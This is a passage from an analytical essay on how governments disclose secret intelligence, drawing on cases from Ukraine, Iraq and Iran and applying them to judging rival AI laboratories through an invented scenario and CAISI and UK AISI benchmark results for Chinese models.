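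The photographs showed troops and equipment, but not what Putin meant to do with them. Harrington quotes an unnamed European diplomat who, in November 2021, still saw no intention to invade despite mounting evidence of the build-up. The evidence for the intention was secret, and Dylan and Maguire write that the Americans and British could not share their sources even with France. Similarly, an image of a data centre doesn't show what the AI systems developed there can do.

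Missing evidence was only one reason for the French disbelief. French analysts assumed that Russia was bluffing. They had also distrusted American and British assumptions before the Iraq war, and they suspected, correctly, that the new disclosures were meant to influence French policy. France suggested publicly almost until the eve of the invasion that Russia would not invade, and its head of military intelligence lost his job afterwards. In Germany, the new government of Olaf Scholz wanted better relations with Moscow and was defending a gas pipeline from Russia. Fuller evidence might have changed the French analysis, but it would not have removed Germany's interest in the pipeline.

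The method met with skepticism in Washington too. On 3 February 2022 Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, told reporters that Russia was planning a fake attack, including a film of fake victims, as a pretext for war. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked to see the declassified information. Price answered that he had just delivered it, and Lee replied that Price had only made allegations. The NSC concluded that its disclosures would work only if they were credible enough to overcome America's record of bad intelligence and propaganda.

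Harrington says a claim like this is hard to judge even later, because if no film appears, the intelligence may have been wrong or the Russians may have dropped the plan because the Americans had exposed it. In this case, an explosion in the separatist region of Donetsk on 18 February, followed by local leaders' appeals for Russian help, broadly matched the predicted plot.

The disclosures did not prevent the invasion. Kirby says they delayed it by at least a week, but Dylan and Maguire think only Russian records could show whether the disclosures disrupted Moscow's plans. The disclosures more clearly weakened Russia's excuse for war. By mid-February Scholz had publicly dismissed Russia's claim of genocide in eastern Ukraine as ridiculous, although he did not change German policy on arms or the pipeline until Russia recognised the breakaway regions and invaded.

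The invasion also proved the agencies right. If their warning had prevented it, their reputation might have suffered, as in 1961, when Britain sent forces to protect Kuwait from an Iraqi attack it believed was imminent. No attack came, so nobody could show that there would have been one.

The White House kept using the method after the invasion, with mixed results. Sullivan's deputy said that the releases had deterred Russian arms deals with China and Iran, but months of disclosures failed to stop North Korean weapons from reaching Russia.

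### Letting somebody else speak

A government can have an unnamed official give the claim to a reporter, which leaves the agency free to disown it. This hides the official's identity but doesn't necessarily protect the intelligence source. Aimen Dean was a valuable British agent inside al-Qaeda until someone, allegedly in Vice President Dick Cheney's office, briefed a journalist about him.

A rival may also treat a claim from an unnamed official as government policy. In spring 2022 unnamed American officials told reporters that US intelligence had helped Ukraine to kill Russian generals. Biden called such talk reckless and told his intelligence chiefs and defence secretary that it had to stop. Dylan and Maguire doubt that Putin would distinguish an unauthorised leak from a planned release. Readers at home are in a worse position than Putin because they don't know who is speaking or why.

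Allies can provide better cover when they could plausibly have obtained the information themselves. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain showed it to the Americans privately and took care that they could publish it without alerting Germany that its code had been broken. British agents had obtained another copy in Mexico City, so the Germans could believe the telegram had leaked there.

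Outside investigators and companies can also publish their own evidence. In 2018 the British government drew on the findings of Bellingcat, which works from public data, when it accused Russia of trying to kill the defector Sergei Skripal. For copying campaigns such as the distillation described in September 2026, an American developer could publish its own server records while the agencies stayed silent. Readers would at least know that the developer was accusing a competitor.

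### Waiting, or answering in private

Waiting to publish protects a source because more people usually learn a secret as time passes, and an informant may have moved to another job. It also gives the agency time to check its conclusion. In 1949, American analysts used the twenty days between the first detection of radioactive debris and Truman's statement to confirm that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

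Information can also lose its value while officials wait to publish it. In 2014 senior American intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from revealing what they knew about the unmarked Russian soldiers in Ukraine. NATO could publish only commercial satellite images of the build-up near the border. Officials in 2021 regarded this as a mistake and cited it when they chose to disclose intelligence sooner. A laboratory may replace an AI model before officials can safely describe it.

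Officials can also refuse to confirm or deny a story. Americans call this a Glomar response, after a CIA salvage ship that the agency refused to discuss in the 1970s. It protects a source only if officials use it consistently. If they deny false stories about a rival's laboratory but decline to comment on true ones, anyone can infer that a story is true when they decline to comment. So they have to leave some false and frightening stories uncorrected. When the FBI and CISA declined to comment on the AI-assisted break-in reported in December 2026, readers could not tell whether the story was right.

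Legislators with security clearance can hear more. On 17 October 1949, less than a month after Truman's announcement, Hillenkoetter appeared at a secret hearing of the congressional committee on atomic energy. He said his agency's estimate had been wrong by only a few months. The chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, then read out the agencies' own estimates, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Another senator asked how the Soviets could have found the best method without help. Part of the answer came some months later, when the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the Manhattan Project.

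McMahon could challenge the director because he had the secret text, which no journalist had. But voters couldn't hear the exchange, and a legislator who learns something decisive in a closed briefing can't use it to explain a vote. Each briefing also increases the number of people who might reveal the secret.

### Giving the evidence to an international body

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that governments often want to expose a country that is breaking international rules but hold back to protect their sources and methods. They say an international organisation can ease this problem if it can receive the evidence, keep it secret, analyse it and act on it.

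One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A government can privately tell the IAEA where to look. Inspectors then visit and gather their own evidence, which they can discuss without mentioning the tip. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes national intelligence agencies and international inspectors as complementary. The agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while the inspectors have the legitimacy to go in and confirm or disprove an allegation.

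Carnegie and Carson tested their argument with new data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the IAEA and with an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that as the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing follows directly from their argument, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy alone. The agency also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, and if the reforms happened at the same time, their effects would be hard to separate.

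The paper acknowledges that this arrangement conflicts with the ideal of openness, because the public and the accused state have to trust findings whose sources they can't examine. States with large intelligence services also gain influence over the inspectors, because they choose which tips to pass on and may stay silent about their allies.

Governments may also have a reason for secrecy besides protecting sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. An enforcer who understands this will publicise violations selectively. That may be wise, but a government that only wanted to hide an embarrassing case could make the same argument.

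No international body has comparable rights to inspect AI laboratories. If one did, a sudden visit to a single laboratory would suggest that somebody had informed on it. Regular visits to every laboratory would hide the informant much better.

### Disclosure as coercion

All these methods treat the rival's reaction as a drawback, but governments sometimes disclose intelligence to provoke a reaction. Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman, who study Israeli intelligence, write in *Coercive Disclosure* (2019) that Israel has increasingly used deliberate disclosure to put pressure on opponents. In a later article, they argue that exposure can threaten an adversary, narrow its choices and force it to change its plans. They study Israel's campaign, from 2017 onward, against the missile-making programme of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.

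Their other case is Turkey's campaign against Saudi Arabia and the United States after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018. Turkish intelligence shared a transcript of the killing with other services, and CNN published parts of it through a non-Turkish source. When the article appeared, Turkey had still not released the recording itself. It could press Saudi Arabia while withholding its best evidence.

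Riemer and Sobelman find that coercive disclosure can fail, or only partly succeed, against an opponent that is determined or can withstand outside pressure. Riemer (2022), in *First an Inch, then a Mile*, adds that disclosure could expose sources, weaken deterrence, escalate a conflict, invite ridicule and politicise intelligence.

If a government exposes a secret AI project, the laboratory's easiest response is probably to tighten its security and carry on. The government would then lose its source without getting the slowdown it might have hoped for.

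### Three versions of one judgement

In the invented case, suppose the agency secretly puts the probability that the laboratory has a model able to automate much of AI research at 60 per cent, and has low confidence in that judgement. The minister could say any of the following in public:

- "Laboratories in that country very likely have unreleased models that are better at AI research than their released ones."
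- "At least one laboratory in that country probably has an unreleased model that can automate much of AI research."
- "The laboratory's unreleased model can probably propose experiments, run them and interpret the results with little human help, and its data centre is drawing far more electricity."

The general version uses "very likely" because a broader claim is more likely to be true. If the minister kept "probably" there, she would understate how likely the agency thinks the claim is. In the other two versions she keeps the agency's "probably", and under the American rules a separate sentence would follow: "We have low confidence in this judgement."

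In this example, which also uses invented figures, the laboratory's head of security first puts the chance of an informant at 10 per cent. He thinks that if there is one, he has a 60 per cent chance of hearing a revealing statement. If he uses that same 60 per cent for each version of the statement, his suspicion after hearing it depends on how likely the agency was to say it without an informant.

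| Version | Chance of hearing it without an informant | His suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General | 55% | 11% |
| "At least one laboratory" | 20% | 25% |
| Detailed | 5% | 57% |

The general version protects the informant almost completely, but legislators could have guessed as much, since developers usually test a model before releasing it.

When the agency writes "at least one laboratory", legislators learn what the ability is, how probable it is and how weak the evidence is, which is what they most need for their vote, but not why the agency believes it. Leaving out the laboratory's name protects the informant less than it seems to, because the laboratory that has the model will recognise itself. Most of the protection comes from the many other ways the agency could have reached the same conclusion, such as guesswork, gossip or published papers.

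The detailed version more than doubles the suspicion but gives the legislators little more they can use. The electricity evidence may also mislead them. Because they can check it, they may think the whole claim is based on it, when the agency is relying on the informant. The head of security won't make that mistake, because he knows that an electricity meter can't show whether a model interprets its own experiments.

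The "at least one laboratory" version is therefore the best of the three to publish. But under the Biden administration's rule, the minister could not use it, because the agency has only low confidence in the judgement. She could give the general version in public and the rest to cleared legislators in a closed session, where they could ask how often the informant had been right before. Some legislators would then have to base their votes on reasons they couldn't give their constituents.

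## How much can public testing show without secret intelligence?

A government that tests a rival's released model can explain its evidence without exposing an informant, because the evidence comes from the model. It can name the model, describe the tests and publish the scores.

Testing is easiest when a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its weights. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model. American government testers have downloaded Chinese models and run them on their own servers, so the developers couldn't see the questions or substitute a different model.

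### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small testing office within NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. On 1 May CAISI (2026) reported that the model's capabilities lagged "behind the frontier by about 8 months". The frontier here means the most capable publicly released American models.

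CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the set beforehand, so it couldn't drop a benchmark after seeing the result. Two were not public. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. The other was a restricted set of abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A few outside parties may have seen those puzzles.

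Private tests are useful because a developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory. V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent on the three mathematics benchmarks, all public, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. It did much worse on the private tests, scoring 44 per cent on PortBench against GPT-5.5's 78, and 46 per cent on the puzzles against 79. It was also far behind on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32 per cent against 71.

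Most of the gap therefore comes from three benchmarks. Outsiders can't rerun two of them, and on the hacking challenges CAISI estimated V4's full score after running it on only some of the tasks. So even open testing depends on some secrets. These are much easier to manage than an informant's identity, because CAISI could let a trusted outsider run PortBench, or publish the questions once it stops using them.

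According to DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it had chosen, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, V4's lag was eight months rather than two. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. That match suggests that the two disagree more about which tests to count than about the scores.

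### How nine scores become one

To combine the results, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance. CAISI starts with the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones, and finds the values of θ and δ that fit them best. It gives each of the five fields equal weight.

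CAISI then converts θ to a points scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 means its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times higher. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

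The formula's weakness is that it gives each model a single capability, θ, so a model with a higher θ should do better on every task. Real models are more uneven. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark but trailed it by 39 percentage points on the hacking challenges. A defence ministry concerned mainly with cyberattacks could also reasonably replace the equal weights with others and get a different lag.

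### How points become months

CAISI estimated V4's lag by finding the older American model with the closest score, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted one trend line to the successive best American models and another to the Chinese ones, and found the American line roughly eight months ahead.

If the frontier rises steadily, the calculation is a simple division:

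lag in months = gap in points / points the frontier rises each month

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a Chinese model is 120 points behind the American frontier. The lag is 10 months if the frontier rises 12 points a month, but only 6 months if it rises 20 points a month.

The lag can also shrink while the gap in ability grows. If the gap widened from 120 to 160 points while the frontier's pace rose from 12 to 20 points a month, the lag would fall from 10 months to 8. It would then be accurate to report either that China was catching up or that America was pulling away. The AI blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *On Kimi K3* about 2026, when the lag had fallen but each month contained more progress.

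A lag measured this way shows how long ago American models were at the current Chinese level. It doesn't predict when Chinese models will reach today's American level, because that depends on how fast they improve. If they gained 10 points a month, closing the 120-point gap would take a year, and American models would have improved further by then.

CAISI gives V4's score as 800 ± 28 points, a 95 per cent confidence interval, but qualifies its estimate of V4's lag behind the American frontier only with "about". Its figures imply that the frontier was rising by nearly 60 points a month, so 28 points corresponds to only about two weeks. Using DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks changed the estimated lag by six months. The 28-point margin covers statistical error in the score but not the larger doubt about whether these are the right tests, so it is not equivalent to an intelligence agency's "high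 confidence".

In its previous test of a leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks but did not combine them or estimate how many months the model lagged behind American ones. Kimi slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, 93 per cent to 92, and trailed badly on one of the hacking benchmarks, 40 to 74. A legislator would struggle to tell from these scores how far behind China was. But readers could use them to question CAISI's summary that Kimi was "only a modest improvement" on an earlier DeepSeek model. The two models had the same score on one hacking benchmark, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5 per cent to DeepSeek's 36.7, which many people would call more than modest.

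### Why other testers get other numbers

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and similar to Opus 4.6, released in February, on cyber tasks. CAISI did not state the lag in months, but the release dates imply about six months overall and four in cyber.

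In the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For most of 2025, its estimate had been six to ten months. The institute measured only cyber tasks, a limit that NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* does not mention. The research institute Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

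| Tester | Model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as CAISI summarised it | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI, July 2026, as NDTV reported | Leading open-weight models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
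| Epoch AI, as Tom's Hardware reported | GLM-5.3 | General capability | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement arises because the testers measured different things. CAISI's own cyber figure for GLM-5.2 is within the British range. UK AISI also compared open models with closed ones, which resembles a comparison of Chinese models with American ones only because the best open models are currently Chinese.

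The estimated lag also depends on the date of the estimate. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind on the day it came out. If no better Chinese model had appeared for three months, the lag would have grown to nine months, even though no Chinese laboratory had become less capable. An estimate of the lag made on the day of a big Chinese release will usually be smaller than one made just before it.

Small differences in how testers run a model can also change its score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Two weeks later, in a joint report with the British, it scored 24 per cent on the same benchmark. Neither report explains the change, which is larger than the first report's margin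 of error would suggest.

### What Kimi K3 did to the estimate

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* suggested that the eight-month US lead CAISI had estimated might have collapsed. The main evidence was rankings by Arena, which asks people which of two models' answers they prefer. Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding, which is programming what users see on a screen. In Arena's broader text ranking, it beat Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

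Kimi K3 did much worse on other tests. It scored about 39 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. A single number can't describe the capability of a model that ranks first on one test and scores less than half as high as some rivals on another.

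The two governments' testers published their own results on 23 July, before the weights were out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber tasks, and the testers could run only a selection of these because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2, but it did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models reached that stage in an average of 20 tasks.

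The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi finished the attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended network if someone had already given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, which made it easier than a real attack.

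UK AISI and CAISI did not express Kimi's lag in months. Their combined cyber score for it was based on ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six, and noted that it fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models in an unofficial calculation of Epoch's capability index. I find this more believable than Axios's reading, because Arena measures what people like, and users may not notice a difference that appears only on very hard problems.

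Later events also suggest that the American lead survived. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released newer models. In late November, Tom's Hardware wrote that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to copy American models. On the index it cited, the best American model scored 65 points and the best Chinese model scored 47. But the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse, so some of that gap may come from the new tests.

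A full CAISI evaluation of Kimi K3 might have settled the matter, but by August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) confirmed this in November. The centre has therefore published only cyber results for Kimi K3, whereas it also tested V4 and GLM-5.2 on software engineering, science and mathematics.

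### Released and internal models

All these figures compare released models, and laboratories in both countries may have better internal ones. When Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building its next competitors.

The time a laboratory waits before releasing a model affects the lag. If every model eventually comes out, then:

lag between internal models = lag between released models + leader's delay − follower's delay

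Suppose, for illustration, that released Chinese models are 8 months behind released American ones. If American laboratories hold a new model for 5 months before releasing it and Chinese laboratories hold theirs for 1 month, the internal models are 12 months apart. If the Americans wait 1 month and the Chinese wait 6, the internal models are only 3 months apart. A tester who sees only the released models can't distinguish the two cases. This calculation also can't be used for a model that a government never intends to release.

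A released model may also be deliberately weaker than the internal version. Moonshot announced one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's unusually frank account of how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits, then reduced that ability before releasing the weights. A government that tests the published weights may therefore underestimate the company's cyber capabilities.

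Even a thorough test of the right model doesn't show how people use it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee devoted an annex of their public report to the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. CAISI can measure how well GLM-5.2 attacks a computer, but its tests can't show whether an army has adapted the model or what systems the army has connected it to. The committees also found that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss.

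In the invented case, the minister could tell legislators that the rival country's best released model is about six months behind, and anyone who doubted her could run the public tests. But she couldn't use those tests to show that one laboratory has an internal model able to automate much of AI research.

But good public tests might make it safer for her to mention the suspicion. In the earlier calculation, the laboratory's head of security thought there was a 20 per cent chance of hearing the "at least one laboratory" version without an informant, and his suspicion that there was an informant rose to 25 per cent when he heard it. Suppose published tests showed that the country's released models could already do much of this research. Outsiders might then guess the rest, so he might put the chance of hearing that version without an informant at 40 per cent. His suspicion would then rise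 only to 14 per cent.

### Does anyone believe a government's test?

CAISI has obvious reasons to make China look weaker or more dangerous, and its parent department limits China's access to advanced chips. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it announced that they had "shortcomings and risks" and presented the test results alongside a national security warning. A Chinese reader could fairly read the announcement as a government's case against a competitor.

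But CAISI also publishes results that don't suit Washington. It found that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself. CAISI's claim that Chinese models lag also matches that of Epoch, which isn't part of any government.

The centre's independence has become harder to defend since then. In 2026 it took a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Former officials told Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly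 an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months.

Working with the British makes it harder for either government to adjust a result unnoticed, but Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Private benchmarks make it even harder to convince Chinese officials. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell of Scale AI, who argues that governments need tests that models have never seen, because models learn the widely distributed ones. He is right that governments need such tests, but keeping them private to make cheating harder also prevents a sceptic in Beijing from reproducing the results.

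Accurate tests may not reassure people in Washington. Qian points out that evaluations had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or about to win. Tests of released models can't rule out the hidden advantage that some of them fear.

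## How do public statements come to say more than the evidence supports?

A secret estimate usually passes through several people before the public hears it, and each can leave out some of the uncertainty without lying. In the invented case, suppose the secret report on the rival's model includes the word "probably", a statement of low confidence and another agency's dissent. An editor preparing the public version cuts the dissent to save space and the confidence level to protect the informant. The minister, who has one minute to speak, leaves out "probably". A newspaper then reports that the rival has automated AI research. Readers can't recover the missing caveats because the evidence is still secret.

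American officials did something close to this with their estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002.

### Two versions of the estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on using force against Iraq, the CIA published a white paper based on a new secret estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in a July 2004 report. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* describes the committee's findings, and the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) makes a similar comparison.

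| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | Baghdad "has begun renewed production", probably including the same four |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, but "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
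| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some and could deliver them in several ways | Iraq has some and could deliver them, "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Drones | Probably meant for biological weapons, though Air Force intelligence disagreed | No mention of the Air Force's disagreement |
| When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons | "Low confidence in our ability to assess" this | Nothing |

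Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had removed "we judge" and "we assess" for purely stylistic reasons, because the white paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer seemed right. But they could have written "the intelligence agencies judge", which would have avoided "we" and still shown that these were judgements.

Secrecy could justify some of the other cuts. If the CIA had published "we have little specific information", Iraq would have learned that its stockpile was well hidden. But publishing the Air Force's dissent would have revealed only that American agencies disagreed about Iraq's drones. The dissent mattered to readers because the Air Force was mainly responsible for analysing drone technology. The white paper also left out dissents from the Energy and State Departments about Iraq's nuclear programme, and used "most analysts" where whole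 agencies had disagreed.

The Carnegie Endowment found that the public version also left out some alarming material, including a judgement that Iraq probably had genetically engineered biological weapons. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, was therefore not quite right to say that the changes all pointed towards greater danger. Carnegie's comparison slightly overstates one change, because it quotes the public sentence on chemical production without the words "probably including". Those words hedged which chemicals Iraq was making, but not whether it was making any.

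The omission that mattered most was probably the one about Saddam's intentions. In the secret text, the agencies judged that he was unlikely to attack the United States, or to share his weapons with al-Qaeda, unless he feared for his regime. The argument that Iraq was about to threaten American cities needed three things to be true: Iraq had the weapons, it could get them to the United States, and it would use them without first facing an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first was 80 per cent likely, the second 50 per cent likely if the first was true, and the third 20 per cent likely if both were true. The chance of all three is:

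0.80 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 8%

The white paper stated the first claim as fact, hinted at the second by adding "homeland", and omitted the evidence against the third. Readers could not have arrived at a figure close to 8 per cent.

Publishing an exact copy of the secret estimate would also have misled people. Both the secret and public versions stated without a hedge that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, quotes the Senate committee's finding that the estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports. So the agencies had lost some of the doubt before anyone edited the text for the public.

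### Who made the changes?

The committee's staff spent a year investigating and still couldn't fully explain how the secret text became the public one. George Tenet, who headed the CIA, and Stu Cohen, who had overseen the estimate, both told the staff they didn't know who had added the words about the homeland.

Part of the answer is that the white paper drew on more than the intelligence estimate. The National Security Council had asked for a public paper in May 2002, before Congress requested an estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July. Officials later merged this paper with declassified parts of the estimate. Readers thought they were seeing the agencies' considered view with the secrets removed, but some of the text came from the earlier paper, which the White House had wanted before the agencies had agreed on a view.

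Outsiders could not compare the versions until July 2003, four months after American troops invaded Iraq. That month, the White House released extracts from the secret version, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Six months earlier, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's national assessments, had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy".

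The best-known claim in the dossier was that Iraq could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. The intelligence apparently concerned short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier didn't say so. One newspaper reported that British troops and tourists on Cyprus were 45 minutes from doom. Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, knew the claim was about battlefield weapons. He later told a public inquiry that he had not tried to correct the press.

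British officials also removed a condition from a claim about Saddam's intentions. In a draft, they wrote that he was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Blair's chief of staff objected that this supported the argument that an invasion would create the danger, and they left the condition out of the final text.

In July 2004, a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, published its review of the intelligence. It found no deliberate distortion. It concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence, though not beyond them, and that readers would have thought the evidence fuller and firmer than it was. The Joint Intelligence Committee had put its authority behind a document that ministers were using to make a case. Butler's committee wanted a clearer line between assessment and advocacy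 in future.

### Powell's recordings

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, tried to persuade the UN Security Council by playing intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers. Council members could hear some of the evidence themselves, but still needed Powell to explain it.

In one recording, a headquarters officer mentions a message he sent to a subordinate. In the State Department's translation, the message ordered him to "inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas" for forbidden ammunition. Powell told the Council the order was to "clean out" those areas and "make sure there is nothing there". An officer might inspect old sites because his government wants to obey the UN, but the added words made the order sound like part of a cover-up. Outsiders noticed the difference because the State Department had published its translation.

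Powell's reading had some basis, since the officer also told his subordinate to destroy the message, and Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors before. But American military researchers who later studied captured Iraqi records thought that officers in such conversations had been trying to remove anything that might look like a violation.

The recordings may also have lent credibility to claims they didn't support. Powell said that everything in his speech came from "solid sources", but his description of mobile laboratories for biological weapons relied mainly on an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied. Listeners couldn't have detected his lies from recordings of army officers.

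### Iran and the meaning of "halted"

A statement can mislead readers even when the agencies have good evidence for it. The American estimate on Iran published in December 2007 began by stating with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. Many readers took this to mean that Iran had given up trying to get a bomb.

In a footnote, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on designing and building a weapon, together with secret work on uranium. The definition excluded the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian and was openly continuing. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb, and producing it is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. Iran could therefore halt its "nuclear weapons program" and still move closer to being able to build a weapon.

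Most headlines reported the first sentence, but the agencies were less sure of some nearby judgements. They had only moderate confidence that Iran hadn't restarted the work by mid-2007. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, the group of senior analysts who oversee national estimates, had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the entire programme.

Critics, including the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, argued that the agencies had put the less important part of Iran's activity first. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, replied that its analysts had written the text for officials who already knew about the enrichment. The analysts hadn't expected the government to publish it. The government did so partly because the judgement reversed an earlier estimate, and a leak would have looked like an attempt to hide the reversal. Mike McConnell, the Director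 of National Intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that he would have changed the wording if he'd had more time, and that weapon design was arguably the least significant part of the programme.

Later evidence broadly supports the narrow judgement. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. But the agencies had described what stopped in a phrase that most readers understood differently. Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI. If one said that a rival had halted its superintelligence project, it would matter a great deal whether the rival's laboratories were still training ordinary models on the same chips.

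Kristan Wheaton, a teacher of intelligence analysis, objects in *Looking at the Fine Print* that the agencies attached "high confidence" to statements with no likelihood word, such as the forecast that Iran "will not be technically capable" of making enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. A forecast can't be certain, so readers couldn't tell whether "high confidence" described the strength of the evidence or meant "almost certainly".

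Wheaton also reports a student's thesis on forty years of national estimates. Statements with a likelihood word were accurate about 75 per cent of the time, but those worded as certain were accurate only about half the time. The exact figures need caution, because it isn't obvious how to mark "probably" right or wrong from a single outcome. If they are roughly right, an editor who removes "probably" makes the sentence look more like the agencies' less accurate ones.

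### The Soviet programme that agencies underestimated

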